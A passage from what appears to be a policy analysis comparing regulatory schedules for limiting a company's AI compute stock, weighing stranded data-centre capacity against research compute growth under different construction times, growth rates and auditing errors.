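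The fourth schedule is best for the builder if there are enough customers. By opening day, research may use less than 3 percent of the campus, so nearly all of it has to earn money in other ways. The builder does better than under the five-year limit as long as customers pay for more than about 60 percent of the capacity.

### Slower progress and longer construction

Each cell below gives stranded capacity, followed by growth for research:

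| Schedule | g = 3, two-year build | g = 6, four-year build | g = 3, four-year build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year stock limit | 40%; 243 times | 80%; 7,776 times | 80%; 243 times |
| Yearly, no notice | 97%; 3 times | Nearly 100%; 6 times | Nearly 100%; 3 times |
| Yearly, three years' notice | 50%; 81 times | 96%; 1,296 times | 90%; 81 times |
| Three years' notice plus quarterly use limit | 0%; 1.3 times | 0%; 1.6 times | 0%; 1.3 times |

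The order of the schedules stays the same on both measures, but the case for three years' notice depends on how long construction takes. With a two-year build, notice saves the builder from losing almost everything. With a four-year build, the campus opens just as the first cut takes effect, so at sixfold growth the builder loses nearly as much as it would with no notice. The regulator, meanwhile, has let effective compute grow 1,296-fold instead of sixfold.

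Including auditing errors does change the ranking of the schedules. The proposals for use limits suggest that auditors could miss research on about 6 percent of a company's chips, or 30,000 chips here. If the company used all of them for hidden research, growth would reach about 16,800-fold by year 7 at $g = 6$, more than twice the peak under the five-year limit. At $g = 3$, it would reach about 130-fold, worse than yearly revisions with three years' notice but better than the five-year limit. With a four-year build, the chips run until year 9, and the fourth schedule would allow the most research growth at either rate. Growth is unlikely to stay constant for that long, so the largest figures are very rough.

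The regulator can limit this risk by letting the stock shrink as chips wear out. If it told the company in year 4 that it could not replace its chips in year 7, the company would have three years' notice and lose no working hardware. The 280,000-fold growth for all uses would still be possible just before year 7, so the regulator might also want to cut the stock limit earlier. The same cuts as in the third schedule would limit peak growth for all uses to 1,296-fold, but would again strand 56 percent of the campus's capacity.
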